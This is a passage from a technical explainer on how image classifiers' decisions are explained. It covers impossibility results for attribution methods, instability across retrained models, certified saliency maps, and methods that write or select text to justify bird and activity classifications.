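
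$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le \big(1 - q(\phi)\big) + q(\phi) = 1$$

A second version of the theorem covers groups of pixels, so asking about the whole beak doesn't help. The proof applies to SHAP in its usual form, which fills in missing features with values from other examples. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result when the filled-in values have to be consistent with the visible part of the image, but they didn't prove it.

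### Does this happen in trained networks?

A network that ignores all but one pixel is contrived, and training may never produce anything like it. The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show how often the problem arises in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also studied averages, and proved that for random functions of the form $ax^n - x$, with a suitable baseline, the attribution at $x = 1$ has the wrong sign more than a quarter of the time.

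They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, including three of images (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10). For 20 test examples per dataset, they changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded the output. They then checked whether the attributions predicted which way the output moved and whether the change was unusually large. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tables of measurements, but they also did about as well as guessing on images.

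The image results are less damning than they sound, because each question was about a single pixel, and few people read a saliency map that way. The experiments didn't test how well the maps predict the effect of changing a larger feature, such as a whole beak. They do show that the kind of failure the theorem describes isn't limited to contrived networks, and that a method the theorem doesn't cover can also fail.

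### Asking the network directly

In the one-input example, computing the output at 1.1 is enough to tell $f$ from $g$. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this more generally: decide exactly what the question is, then run the network on inputs that answer it. They proved that this works for detecting whether a network responds to a group of $p$ pixels. The procedure changes the pixels at random $n$ times, by at most $\delta$ each, and reports a response if the output ever rises above its original level. It never raises a false alarm on a network whose output can't rise, and it detects a possible rise of at least $\varepsilon$ with probability of at least

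$$1 - \left(1 - \Big(\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Big)^{p}\right)^{n}$$

where $L$ limits how fast the output can change. With $L = 1$, pixel changes of up to 5% and a rise of 1% to detect, a watermark of ten pixels takes roughly 20,000 forward passes for a 90% chance of detection. By the same formula, a single pixel takes 5 and a watermark of 20 pixels about 210 million. In the worst case, no other way of choosing the inputs can do much better.

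A narrower question takes far less computation to answer. For example, one extra forward pass is enough to check whether painting the watermark gray lowers the score. But that check answers only one question, whereas a saliency map is appealing because it seems to answer many at once.

The theorem doesn't apply to attribution methods that lack completeness or linearity. The plain gradient isn't complete, and Bilodeau and colleagues proved that it correctly identifies whether the output responds to a sufficiently small change. Integrated gradients can fail even at this, because its attributions also depend on the network's behavior far away, at the baseline. But how small the change must be depends on the network, and the gradient misses saturated evidence. Occlusion measures exactly how the output changes when one region is hidden with one color, but its scores don't sum to a meaningful total,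 and it misses redundant evidence. RISE and the meaningful perturbations method also fall outside the theorem, and Bilodeau and colleagues regard them as better in practice for many purposes, although no one has proved when they are reliable.

Sarpong and Commey conclude more broadly that every attribution method defines importance through its own assumptions. They cite an experiment with six methods and four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

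### Equally good models that disagree

Another impossibility result concerns retraining. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved in *The Attribution Impossibility* that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A ranking is "faithful" here if it agrees with the importance scores an attribution method gives for a particular model, whether or not those scores are themselves faithful to the model. It is "stable" if it is the same for every model that training might have produced. It is "complete" if it orders every pair of features, which is unrelated to whether attributions add up to the output.

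The proof starts from the Rashomon effect, which in machine learning means that many different models fit the same data about equally well. Suppose one good model gives the beak a higher score than the neck, and another does the reverse. A complete ranking must put one above the other, say the beak above the neck. If the ranking is also stable, it keeps that order for the second model, which makes it unfaithful to that model. So no ranking can be complete, stable and faithful.

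Caraker and colleagues use symmetry to show that such pairs of models exist. If two features are interchangeable in the data, swapping their roles in a model swaps their scores without changing its accuracy. Training that involves chance and favors neither feature will then produce each ordering of the scores half the time. The argument fails if the features are uncorrelated, if training always yields the same model, or if the training method inherently favors one feature.

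Correlated features change places in the importance ranking often only if they are also about equally useful. On a table of breast tumor measurements, two measures of size with a correlation of 0.98 changed places in 48% of comparisons between retrained tree models. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, did so in only 2%. Small neural networks were less stable overall, with 87% of feature pairs changing places in more than a tenth of comparisons, against 37% for the trees. When the attribution was repeated for one fixed network with different random samples, only 11% of pairs were that unstable, so most of the disagreement came from differences between the networks.

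The proposed remedy is to train many models and average their importance scores. Interchangeable features then come out roughly tied, so the ranking is stable but no longer complete. The ranking also describes what such models tend to learn, not what the model in use has learned. Even 25 models may be too few. For the two measures of tumor size, the order still changed in 30% of comparisons between averages of 25 models. It stopped changing at 50, but the experiment had only 50 models in all, so this may be only because every average used the same models.

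### Do neighboring pixels change places?

The contradiction also applies to images, where neighboring pixels are very strongly correlated. If two equally good networks rank two pixels of a photo in opposite orders, no fixed ranking can agree with both. The symmetry argument applies less well, because it requires that swapping two inputs turn one possible network into another. This holds if the first layer has a separate weight for each pixel. But a convolution uses the same kernel everywhere, so a convolutional network generally can't reproduce the effect of swapping two pixels. Caraker and colleagues count neural networks in general as meeting the condition, but for convolutional networks, experiments have to show the disagreement between equally good networks.

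Their own test on images used boosted decision trees and pictures of the digits 0 and 1 with only 64 pixels. About 28% of the pixel pairs were unstable, by the same threshold of a tenth. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence for convolutional networks in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*. They trained groups of 100 ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST. Within each group, they varied either one source of chance, such as the starting weights or the order of the training images, or all of them. They then compared the saliency maps of networks that gave the same image the same label, using four methods, including the plain gradient, integrated gradients and occlusion.

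Apicella and colleagues found that equally accurate networks can base the same label on different parts of the input. But the maps didn't necessarily agree less when there were more near-optimal networks, so the number of good models isn't enough to predict the disagreement. The researchers also caution that different maps don't prove that the networks work differently inside.

Two adjacent pixels of a beak can swap ranks with hardly any effect on how people read the map, since they look at the whole bright patch. Scoring regions instead of pixels has much the same effect as treating neighboring pixels as tied. The problem returns with larger parts that occur together, as a grebe's beak and neck do in most photos. One network may rely on the beak and another, equally accurate, on the neck. Their maps should then differ, and both may be faithful in the ordinary sense. Neither map shows that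 the beak or the neck is what identifies a grebe, and either map may change when the network is retrained.

### Maps that change when the photo looks the same

Even with a single fixed network, the map can change when the photo looks unchanged. Ghorbani and colleagues (2019) called an explanation fragile if someone can construct an input that looks the same to a person and gets the same prediction but a substantially different explanation. Sarpong and Commey note that deliberate manipulation can produce arbitrary maps while barely changing the prediction.

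A one-input function shows how this is possible for gradients:

$$f(x) = x + 0.01\sin(1000x), \qquad f'(x) = 1 + 10\cos(1000x)$$

At $x = 0$ the gradient is 11. At $x = 0.00314$ it is about −9, although the output has risen by only 0.003. The ripples dominate the gradient even though they hardly affect the output.

The gradient is correct at both points, so a fragile map isn't necessarily unfaithful. But such a map does little to explain why the network labels the image a grebe, because the reason would have to change whenever the camera added a little noise. Fragility also lets someone who controls the input choose which map an inspector sees.

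### What a certified map guarantees

*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz et al., 2025) offers a guarantee against small changes that works with any attribution method. The procedure adds random noise to the photo many times and computes a saliency map for each noisy copy. In each map, it labels the top $K$ percent of pixels "important" and the rest "unimportant". If a pixel gets the same label in more than a fraction $\tau$ of the copies, where $\tau$ is at least one half, the procedure certifies the pixel with that label. Otherwise, it abstains and leaves the pixel blank.

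The guarantee holds for any change to the photo whose length is less than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$$

The length is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values, $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve. The formula works because the noisy copies of two similar photos overlap heavily. If a pixel is important in, say, 75% of the noisy copies of one photo, it must be important in most noisy copies of any photo within distance $R$. A computer can only estimate that percentage from a sample of noisy copies, so the certificate has a small chance of error, which the user sets in advance.

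The radius can be very small. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a noise level of 0.25 and $\tau = 0.75$, it is about 0.17. A single color value can then change by 0.17, but brightening every value in a 224 by 224 photo by one of the usual 255 steps gives a change of length 1.5, about nine times the radius. The map may well stay stable under such a change, but it is not guaranteed to. More noise widens the radius, but it also means computing the maps from worse pictures.

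Earlier certificates gave one number for the whole image, such as the share of top-ranked pixels guaranteed to stay top-ranked. Anani and colleagues object that a few unstable pixels can make this number low, and that it doesn't show where the map is reliable. Their certificate shows which parts are reliable, but only for the smoothed, two-label map, not for the original scores.

A certificate also doesn't show that the certified pixels affect the network's output. A map that always marked the middle of the picture would be certified at every pixel, but it would fail the randomization tests. Anani and colleagues therefore also measured how well the certified pixels located objects and how far the network's confidence fell when those pixels were removed. Across 12 attribution methods and five ImageNet classifiers, they found that LRP and RISE best balanced certification, localization and the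 drop in confidence.

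## How can a network be trained to write a sentence justifying its classification?

A sentence can name the feature that mattered to a classification, such as the color or shape of a grebe's eye, while a saliency map can only mark the grebe's head. In 2016, Hendricks and colleagues built a network that writes such sentences about photos of birds. Unlike an ordinary captioning network, it receives the classifier's label along with the photo, and its training rewards sentences from which the species can be identified.

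### How the writer works

The classifier assigns each photo to one of 200 North American species and is right 84% of the time. It passes its predicted label to the sentence-writing network, along with the 8,192 numbers in its next-to-last layer, which summarize the photo. The label must also be a list of numbers, so the researchers trained a separate captioning network and averaged its internal state over all the training sentences for each species.

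A recurrent network writes the sentence one word at a time, keeping a memory of the earlier words. Its lower layer takes in the previous word. Its upper layer combines the lower layer's output with the photo's features and the label, and gives every word in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. A program draws a word from these probabilities, feeds it back into the network, and repeats until it draws an end marker. The result completes an opening such as "This is a western grebe because".

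The label helps when the photo is ambiguous. If the features don't show whether a patch of red is an eye or an eyebrow, the species label can settle it. But the label also lets the network mention a red eye that isn't visible.

### Two training objectives

The relevance loss trains the writer to reproduce the sentences that people wrote about the training photos. For a batch of $N$ sentences, it is

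$$L_R = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\log p(w_{t+1}\mid w_{0:t}, I, C)$$

Here $w_t$ is the $t$-th word of the human sentence, $I$ is the photo and $C$ is the species. This is a negative log-likelihood, which is low when the writer gives each next human word a high probability. The paper omits the minus sign, although training minimizes the negative log-likelihood. If the next human word is "red", giving it a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, and 0.1 adds 2.3.

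The relevance loss doesn't favor distinctive sentences. People often write something like "This is a white bird with grey wings", which fits many species, and the writer can keep the loss low by imitating them. Hendricks and colleagues therefore added a discriminative loss. They first trained another network to guess the species from a human sentence alone. It was right for only 22% of new sentences, but random guessing would be right for 0.5%. During the writer's training, this sentence classifier reads each sentence $\tilde w$ that the writer produces. The reward is the probability it gives to the correct species:

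$$R_D(\tilde w) = p(C \mid \tilde w)$$

The reward applies to whole sentences because a description can be distinctive even when its parts are not. Neither "black" nor "red eye" alone is enough to identify a bronzed cowbird, but an all-black bird with a bright red eye probably is one.

Training minimizes $L_R - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[R_D(\tilde w)]$, where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the reward. There are far too many possible sentences to compute the average exactly, so the computer samples some. Backpropagation can't pass through this sampling, though. A tiny change in the weights shifts the word probabilities smoothly, but the sampled sentence either stays the same or jumps to different words. REINFORCE, a standard algorithm from reinforcement learning, avoids the problem by differentiating the probabilities instead of the sentence. Because $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$,

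$$\nabla_W\,\mathbb{E}[R_D(\tilde w)] = \sum_{\tilde w} R_D(\tilde w)\,\nabla_W\, p(\tilde w) = \mathbb{E}\big[R_D(\tilde w)\,\nabla_W \log p(\tilde w)\big]$$

where $W$ stands for the writer's weights. Since the reward is $p(C\mid\tilde w)$, one sampled sentence gives this gradient for the whole objective:

$$\nabla_W L_R - \lambda\, p(C\mid\tilde w)\,\nabla_W \log p(\tilde w)$$

Each training step makes the sampled sentence more likely, in proportion to its reward. Suppose the network samples "a white bird with gray wings", with a reward of 0.02, and "a black bird with a red eye", with a reward of 0.6. The sentence about the red eye gets thirty times as much weight in the update.

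### Results on 200 species

The photos come from CUB, a collection of 11,788 bird pictures, each with several human descriptions. Hendricks and colleagues compared the full writer with four reduced versions. CIDEr measures how closely a sentence resembles the human descriptions of the same photo by counting shared word sequences, with more weight given to rare ones such as "red eyes". For the class rank, the researchers compared each sentence with the descriptions of all 200 species and recorded where the correct species ranked by similarity. Two experienced bird watchers also ranked the five sentences for each of 91 photos by how well each explained the label.

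| What the writer receives | Discriminative loss? | CIDEr (higher is better) | Class rank (lower is better) | Bird watchers' mean rank (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo and label (full version) | Yes | 56.7 | 13.1 | 2.78 |
| Photo only | Yes | 51.9 | 19.8 | 3.22 |
| Photo and label | No | 44.7 | 17.7 | 2.97 |
| Label only | No | 43.8 | 15.8 | 2.92 |
| Photo only | No | 42.0 | 24.4 | 3.11 |

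The full version did best on every measure, but the bird watchers preferred it only slightly. Its mean rank was 2.78 on a scale of 1 to 5, close to the 3 that indifference would produce, and the paper gives no margin of error. The bird watchers ranked the photo-only version with the discriminative loss last, although it had the second-highest score on CIDEr, which measures resemblance to human descriptions, so such resemblance is a poor guide to what experts consider a good explanation.

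In another test, five crowd workers used a sentence to pick the right one of two photos. Four of the five picked correctly for 56% of 200 birds with the full version's sentences and for 52% with ordinary captions, a difference of about eight birds.

The label-only version never receives the photo and produces the same sentence for every bird of a species. Its sentences still matched people's descriptions of the photos slightly better than the photo-only version's did, with a CIDEr score of 43.8 against 42.0. When Hendricks and colleagues added the discriminative loss to the label-only version's training, its score rose to 51.7, about the same as the photo-only version with that loss.

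Birds of one species mostly look alike, and the scores cover only photos that the classifier had labeled correctly, so the label carried a lot of information about the picture. A sentence can therefore fit a photo well without depending on it. The photo does contribute something, though. The label-only version gave every downy woodpecker a red spot on its head, while in the paper's examples the full version mentioned the spot only for the bird that had one.

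### Does the sentence describe the classifier?

Neither objective involves the classifier's reasons. The human sentences come from *Learning Deep Representations of Fine-grained Visual Descriptions* (2016), which hired crowd workers to describe birds, not to explain a classification. The workers weren't told the species and were asked to leave out the background. So if a classifier recognized grebes by the water, the sentence-writing network would have no examples that taught it to mention water, and it would mention the eye or the beak instead. The discriminative loss doesn't correct this, because it rewards whatever helps another network recognize the species from the text.

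The network that writes the sentence receives the classifier's internal features, which may well contain traces of what determined the label, but training does not reward the network for reporting them.

In a preprint of the paper, Hendricks and colleagues also gave the sentence-writing network wrong labels. For a photo of a Baltimore oriole, which is orange and black, the label "painted bunting" produced a sentence about a red belly, a green head and a yellow throat. The researchers point out that red and yellow are close to the oriole's orange, so the photo still had some influence. But the label led the network to mention a green head, which the bird didn't have.

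The effect is harder to notice when the wrong label comes from the classifier. In the published version of the paper, the classifier mistakes a Laysan albatross for a cactus wren, and the writer justifies the label by citing brown and white spots and a long pointed beak. Hendricks and colleagues note that sentences about errors often mention features that the photo shares with the predicted species. Such a sentence makes a reasonable case for the wrong label but doesn't reveal what caused the mistake.

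The researchers' defense is that they aimed at justification, not introspection. By that standard, the missing connection to the classifier's reasons is not a flaw, but the false mention of a green head still is, because a justification has to be true of the photo.

### Checking each phrase against the photo

The writer can pick up a feature that is typical of a species and mention it even when the photo doesn't show it. Hendricks, Hu and colleagues (2017), in *Grounding Visual Explanations (Extended Abstract)*, give the example of a pigeon guillemot with a black beak, which the 2016 writer described as having an orange one. Their remedy is the phrase critic, a separate network that checks sentences against the photo. Hendricks, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Grounding Visual Explanations*, describe the full method:

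1. The 2016 writer produces 100 candidate sentences for the photo.
2. A program splits each sentence into phrases such as "red beak" and "black face".
3. A grounding model, already trained to find described objects in everyday photos, draws a box around the best match for each phrase and scores the match.
4. The phrase critic combines the phrases, boxes and match scores into a single score $S$ for the sentence.
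5. The program discards sentences that the writer considers too improbable and keeps the one with the highest $S$. Without the filter, a sentence that mentioned the same long neck twice could win.

The match scores can't simply be averaged, because they aren't comparable between body parts. A correct "yellow belly" may score much lower than a correct "yellow eye", since a belly has less definite edges. To train the critic, the researchers took human sentences and changed some of the details, for instance turning a red head into a black one. The loss compares the true sentence with the altered one:

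$$L_{\text{rank}} = \max\big(0,\; S_{\text{altered}} - S_{\text{true}} + 1\big)$$

It reaches zero once the true sentence scores at least 1 point higher.

Crowd workers then checked the chosen sentences for 2,000 photos. With the critic, 62% of the sentences were correct in every phrase, compared with 52% when the program chose by fluency alone. (The text of the paper gives 60% and 51%.) Averaging the match scores without the critic gave 50%, so the improvement came from the training on altered sentences. Even with the critic, more than a third of the sentences contained an error. One bird with a black beak was holding a red fruit, and the chosen sentence described its beak as red.

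The critic can also produce sentences about why a bird is not another species. It takes phrases from the explanation of a similar-looking photo of the other species and negates the one that fits the present photo worst. For a photo of a crested auklet, the sentence rules out a red-faced cormorant because the bird lacks "a long flat bill". The classifier plays no part in choosing the phrase, and the experiments don't test whether a longer bill would change the classifier's label, although the sentence sounds like a prediction that it would.

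The phrase critic therefore reduces the number of false statements about the photo without adding information about the classifier. Its sentences are more convincing than the 2016 writer's, but there's no reason to think they are more faithful.

### Contrasting the label with a rival

The discriminative loss rewards a sentence for distinguishing a species from all the others at once, but people often want to know why a bird is one species rather than a specific alternative. A long beak distinguishes a rufous hummingbird from most birds, but not from a ruby-throated hummingbird. In *Context-aware Captions from Context-agnostic Supervision*, Vedantam, Bengio and colleagues (2017) let the user choose which species to compare against.

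Their method needs no further training. It runs the same writer with two different labels and looks for a sentence that is likely under the target label $c_t$ and unlikely under the rival label $c_d$:

$$\hat s = \arg\max_s\;\Big[\log p(s\mid c_t, I) - (1-\lambda)\log p(s\mid c_d, I)\Big]$$

Here $\lambda$ is a setting between 0 and 1, unrelated to the weight in the 2016 loss. At $\lambda = 1$ the rival has no effect, and the result is an ordinary caption.

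The search builds the sentence word by word. Suppose the target is a black-throated blue warbler and the rival is a black-and-white warbler. The made-up probabilities below are for the first word, and the score uses $\lambda = 0.5$.

| Word | Probability with the target label | Probability with the rival label | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| white | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.44 |
| blue | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.75 |

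An ordinary caption would begin with "white", since both birds have white bellies. The contrast makes "blue" win.

To test this, Vedantam and colleagues showed crowd workers a photo of one species next to six photos of a similar one, and asked for a description of the first bird that wouldn't fit the others. They collected five such descriptions for each of 3,161 combinations of photo, target species and similar species. On a variant of CIDEr, sentences scored 18.4 when written with the contrast and 12.3 without it. Adding the contrast to the 2016 model raised its score only from 20.4 to 21.5, presumably because the model had already learned many distinctive features through the discriminative loss.

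Here too, a version that never received the photo did fairly well. It scored 16.1, beating the ordinary captions, which were written with access to both the photo and the label. But for a photo of a green kingfisher, it mentioned a red chest that the bird in the photo didn't have.

The method also worked without species labels. When two everyday photos had nearly the same ordinary caption, people picked the intended photo 74% of the time using the contrasting captions and 53% of the time using the ordinary ones.

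If $\lambda$ is too low, the sentences become incoherent, as in "green green green". And if people describe two species in the same words, the writer has nothing to contrast. Like the phrase critic, the method leaves out the classifier's reasons. Vedantam and colleagues say they want to explain the difference between two species to people, not to rationalize a classifier's decision. Their method doesn't need a classifier, because the user supplies both labels.

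### Training on reasons and pointing to the evidence

Park, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Multimodal Explanations*, collected sentences written as reasons, which the bird descriptions were not. They asked workers to complete the sentence "I can tell the person is doing (action) because" for 18,030 photos of people doing 397 activities. They also collected reasons for the correct answers to about 33,000 questions about photos, such as "Is this a healthy meal?" Other workers outlined the parts of the photo that best justified an answer.

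The network PJ-X points to a region of the photo and writes a sentence. It first chooses an answer using an attention map, a 14 by 14 grid of weights that determines how much each part of the photo counts. It then uses the photo, the question and its answer to compute a second attention map, and a recurrent network writes the sentence from the features this map selects. Training used only the sentences and the correct answers, so the network learned where to point without any examples of pointing.

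Judges compared 1,000 generated sentences from each dataset with human ones, without knowing which was which. They rated PJ-X's sentence as good as or better than the human one for 45% of the questions and 38% of the activities. When Park and colleagues trained the same network on descriptions instead of reasons, the figures fell to 35% and 23%. For the 2016 bird network, retrained on descriptions of the activity photos, the figure was 17%.

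These are much better justifications, but they still give people's reasons for the correct answer. On the activity photos, the regions people had outlined had a correlation of 0.39 with the attention map behind the sentence, but only 0.01 with the map the network had used to choose the answer. On the questions, the correlations were 0.34 and 0.22. So PJ-X points where a person would point, even when it recognized the activity from other parts of the photo. The map used to choose the answer is less plausible, but it is the one that directly affected the answer.

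*Attentive Explanations* (Park, Hendricks and colleagues, 2016), an earlier version of the 2018 paper, showed one map for the network's decision and another for its justification, and noted that the network needn't attend to the same evidence in both. In one example, the answer "skiing" drew on the skis and legs, while the justification pointed to other evidence. A reader who has both maps can at least notice such a mismatch. The 2018 paper presents only the map behind the sentence as the network's pointing.

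Some of the sentences also had little to do with the photo. In the earlier version, 30% of the explanations for questions were exact copies of training sentences, compared with fewer than 1% of the explanations for activities. In other cases, the explanation did depend on the photo. When the question was where a picture was taken, the network answered "airport" for two different photos and explained the answer by planes and trucks in one and by a baggage carousel in the other.

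PJ-X's wrong answers raise the same problem as the wrong bird labels. When asked "Should we stop?" about a photo with a red light, it answered "no" and explained that the light was green. Park and colleagues suggest that the network mistook the color of the light. That may be right, but the part that writes the explanation had received "no" as an input, and a green light is the usual reason for not stopping, so it could have written the same sentence even if the network had answered "no" for an unrelated reason.

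This dependence on the answer also makes an experiment by Park and colleagues harder to interpret. They showed people a photo and the correct answer, hid the network's answer, and asked whether the network had been right. For activities, people's accuracy rose from 52% without an explanation to 81% with PJ-X's sentence and map. But a sentence about pushing a lawn mower over the grass practically reveals that the network answered "mowing lawn", so people could do well by comparing that answer with the correct one, even if the explanation was unfaithful.

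### Using the classifier to grade the sentence

More recent methods include the classifier in the training objective. In *WeNLEX* (2026), a network writes a sentence for each disease that a classifier finds in a chest X-ray, and another module turns each sentence into an image. One loss is the distance between the classifier's features for the original X-ray and the average of its features for the generated images. The average is used because the original features mix information about all the diseases. A second loss penalizes the network when the classifier gives a generated image the wrong label.

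This resembles the discriminative loss of 2016, except that the classifier itself scores the sentences. It also has a new weakness, because the image generator has to fill in everything a sentence leaves out. If a sentence about a grebe's red eye led the generator to draw a whole grebe on a lake, the classifier might recognize the bird by the water rather than the eye, and the sentence would still score well.

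*CAuSE* (2025) trains an explainer for classifiers that combine images with text, and measures faithfulness by how well the explainer's predictions agree with the classifier's. This test is limited because two models can agree on their predictions for different reasons. The study also found that explanations that followed the classifier more closely tended to resemble human explanations less. If that holds more widely, scores such as CIDEr can penalize a faithful sentence. For example, if a classifier relied on the water, an accurate explanation would mention the lake and score badly against human descriptions that left out the background.

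## Can a textual explanation be drawn from the classifier's own features?

WeNLEX and CAuSE use the classifier to train or grade a separate explainer. Another approach starts from the numbers inside the classifier and looks for words that match them. Researchers call these methods zero-shot because they don't learn from human-written explanations. Most produce short phrases, such as "orange mottled plumage", instead of sentences. But the classifier has never learned any words, so another model has to translate the numbers into words, and it can translate them incorrectly.

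### Aligning features with text

CLIP is the model usually used to translate between images and text. It has one network for images and another for text, and each turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. Training brings an image's embedding close to that of its caption. The cosine similarity between two embeddings then measures how well a phrase fits a photo. It is 1 if the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular.

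A classifier's features are a different list of numbers. Text-To-Concept, a method from 2023, connects the two with an aligner, $h(z) = Wz + b$, which predicts CLIP's embedding of a photo from the classifier's features. Training chooses $W$ and $b$ to minimize the average squared error over $N$ photos:

$$\min_{W,b}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_x \big\|W f(x) + b - E(x)\big\|^2$$

Here $f(x)$ is the classifier's feature vector for photo $x$, and $E(x)$ is CLIP's embedding of the same photo. Text-To-Concept leaves the classifier unchanged. To explain a label, it compares $h(f(x))$ with the embeddings of candidate phrases and returns the closest phrases.

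The result describes the photo but doesn't give a reason for the label. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2025) shows a photo labeled "cat" for which Text-To-Concept returned "cushions". Suppose, to simplify, that the classifier has two features, cushions with a value of 4 and whiskers with a value of 1, and that the cat logit is 0 × cushions + 3 × whiskers. The feature vector points mostly toward "cushions", although cushions contribute nothing to the logit. The aligner doesn't use the weights 0 and 3, so replacing them with random numbers wouldn't change how Text-To-Concept ranks a given list of phrases.

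### Translating only the features that matter

Yamauchi and colleagues therefore built TEXTER, which selects features before translating them:

1. Integrated gradients scores how much each feature contributes to the class logit, and TEXTER keeps the top six. If the classifier's last step is linear, the score is just the feature's value times its weight.
2. An optimizer builds an artificial picture, the concept image, that activates those six features as strongly as possible.
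3. The classifier processes the concept image, the aligner translates the resulting features, and TEXTER returns the closest of about 130 candidate phrases. A language model writes 100 of these from the class name alone, and a VLM writes 30 from the photo and the class name.

If $U$ is the set of six features, the second step solves

$$x_{\text{con}} = \arg\max_{x'}\;\sum_{j \in U} f_j(x') - \lambda R(x')$$

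where $R$ penalizes unnatural pictures and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. For the cat, TEXTER returned "whisker spots".

For transformers, TEXTER needs a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites a feature vector as a longer list of numbers, most of them zero. Each number tends to respond to one recognizable pattern. The original vision transformer gave the concept image the same label as the photo 11% of the time without the SAE and 99% of the time with it. On ResNet-50, the SAE lowered this rate from 92% to 83%.

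The concept image depends on the photo only through the choice of the six features, so it may contain things that the photo doesn't. In one example, the classifier mistook a water snake for a stick insect, and TEXTER returned "slender antennae". The researchers infer that the classifier took twigs in the background for an insect's limbs. That may be right, but the classifier's stick-insect features could also be ones that usually respond to antennae.

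In the main tests, TEXTER's phrases matched the concept images better than Text-To-Concept's did. This is unsurprising, because TEXTER chooses its phrases by comparing them with those images. Text-To-Concept's phrases matched the original photos better. Neither result shows which method's phrases are more faithful.

A masking test is more informative. Another model found the region each phrase described, and the researchers removed or restored that region and measured how the class score changed. On ResNet-50, TEXTER had a deletion score of 0.280 (lower is better), against 0.308 for Text-To-Concept and 0.300 for phrases chosen at random from the candidates. TEXTER did best on all five networks, often by a small margin, while Text-To-Concept did about as well as random choice. However, masking can't distinguish "cat body" from "striped pattern", since both phrases refer to the same pixels.

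### Scoring a phrase by its effect on the logit

FaithTrace, a later method by the same researchers, scores phrases by their effect on the logit instead of their resemblance to the features. Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2026), in *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions*, first find the direction in which the classifier's features $z$ would have to move to resemble a phrase $t$ more closely:

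$$v_t = \frac{\partial}{\partial z}\cos\big(h(z),\, E(t)\big), \qquad \hat v_t = \frac{v_t}{\|v_t\|}$$

$E(t)$ is CLIP's embedding of the phrase. The phrase's influence is the directional derivative of the class logit $g_c$, which is the rate at which the logit changes as the features move that way:

$$I_c(t) = \nabla_z\, g_c(z)^\top\, \hat v_t$$

Suppose there are two features and the gradient of the grebe logit is (2, −1). If the direction for "red eye" is (0.8, 0.6), its influence is 2 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.6 = 1.0. If the direction for "lake" is (0.6, −0.8), its influence is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2.0, so FaithTrace returns "lake".

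The researchers compared the methods on 1,000 ImageNet photos. The table shows how often the top phrase had a negative influence, meaning that moving toward it would lower the logit it was supposed to explain.

| Method | ResNet-50 | Original vision transformer | Transformer pretrained without labels (DINO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random phrase | 86% | 62% | 79% |
| Text-To-Concept | 39% | 42% | 49% |
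| TEXTER | 25% | 27% | 63% |
| FaithTrace | 4% | 1% | 4% |

FaithTrace was bound to do best in this comparison because it picks the phrase with the highest influence. In a second test, the researchers moved the features by up to 32% of their length and measured the change in the classifier's confidence. FaithTrace did best again, but this test used the same directions as the first, so it would not reveal a mistake in them.

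In one example, a classifier labeled a jay "little blue heron". Text-To-Concept returned "bird in motion", while FaithTrace returned "wetland habitat". Most training photos of little blue herons show wetlands, so the background may well have caused the error. The researchers didn't replace the background to see whether the label changed.

### Is a strong local effect the cause?

Influence measures how the logit would change if the features moved toward the phrase, whether or not the photo shows what the phrase describes. Suppose the cat from the earlier example turns its back to the camera, so the whisker feature is 0. Whiskers then contribute 3 × 0 = 0 to the logit, but increasing the whisker feature would still raise the logit at a rate of 3. FaithTrace could therefore return "whiskers" for a photo that shows none. If the classifier's last step is linear, the gradient in the formula is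 the same for every photo, and only the phrase's direction varies.

In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) found that this distinction also matters when looking for the SAE features in a transformer's patches that support a given feature of the whole image. When they chose 128 patch features only by how strongly a small change in each would affect the image-level feature, 96% of them were inactive in the relevant part of the image. When they multiplied that effect by each feature's activation, they selected features that were present, and edits based on them were more stable.

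### Errors in the translation

The aligner can also attach a phrase to the wrong feature, because it learns whatever helps predict CLIP's embedding. For example, a classifier might have a single feature that measures the length of a bird's neck. If long-necked birds in the training photos usually have red eyes, the aligner will learn to associate a higher value with both "long neck" and "red eye". Increasing the feature then increases the similarity to both phrases, so FaithTrace gives them the same influence, although the classifier has no information about eyes.

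Yamauchi and colleagues checked some directions by generating pictures with features shifted along them. The direction for "vibrant blue plumage" produced blue, feathery structures. The check is useful because a "red eye" direction that actually encoded neck length should produce long necks. However, the paper shows only a few examples.

Another reason for caution is that 86% of the random phrases pointed in a direction that lowered ResNet-50's logit for the predicted class, even though the models had written them for that class. Many of the phrases may have been poor, but the translation may also have contributed. CLIP tends to place text and images in separate regions of its embedding space, so moving toward any phrase may partly involve the same shift away from images.

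A fixed list of phrases can also omit the true cause. For about 4% of photos, none of the 130 phrases had a positive influence on ResNet-50's logit. More seriously, a list can lack the true cause but contain a related phrase that scores well. The phrases come from prompts for features that help distinguish the class in a photo, which favors sensible reasons. The prompts allow backgrounds, so "wetland" can appear on the list, but a photographer's watermark or the small cross in a set of X-rays is less likely to. The list can even include things no photo could show, such as the "distinctive ribbit sound" that Text-To-Concept returned for a photo of a bullfrog.

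### Attaching words to class activation maps

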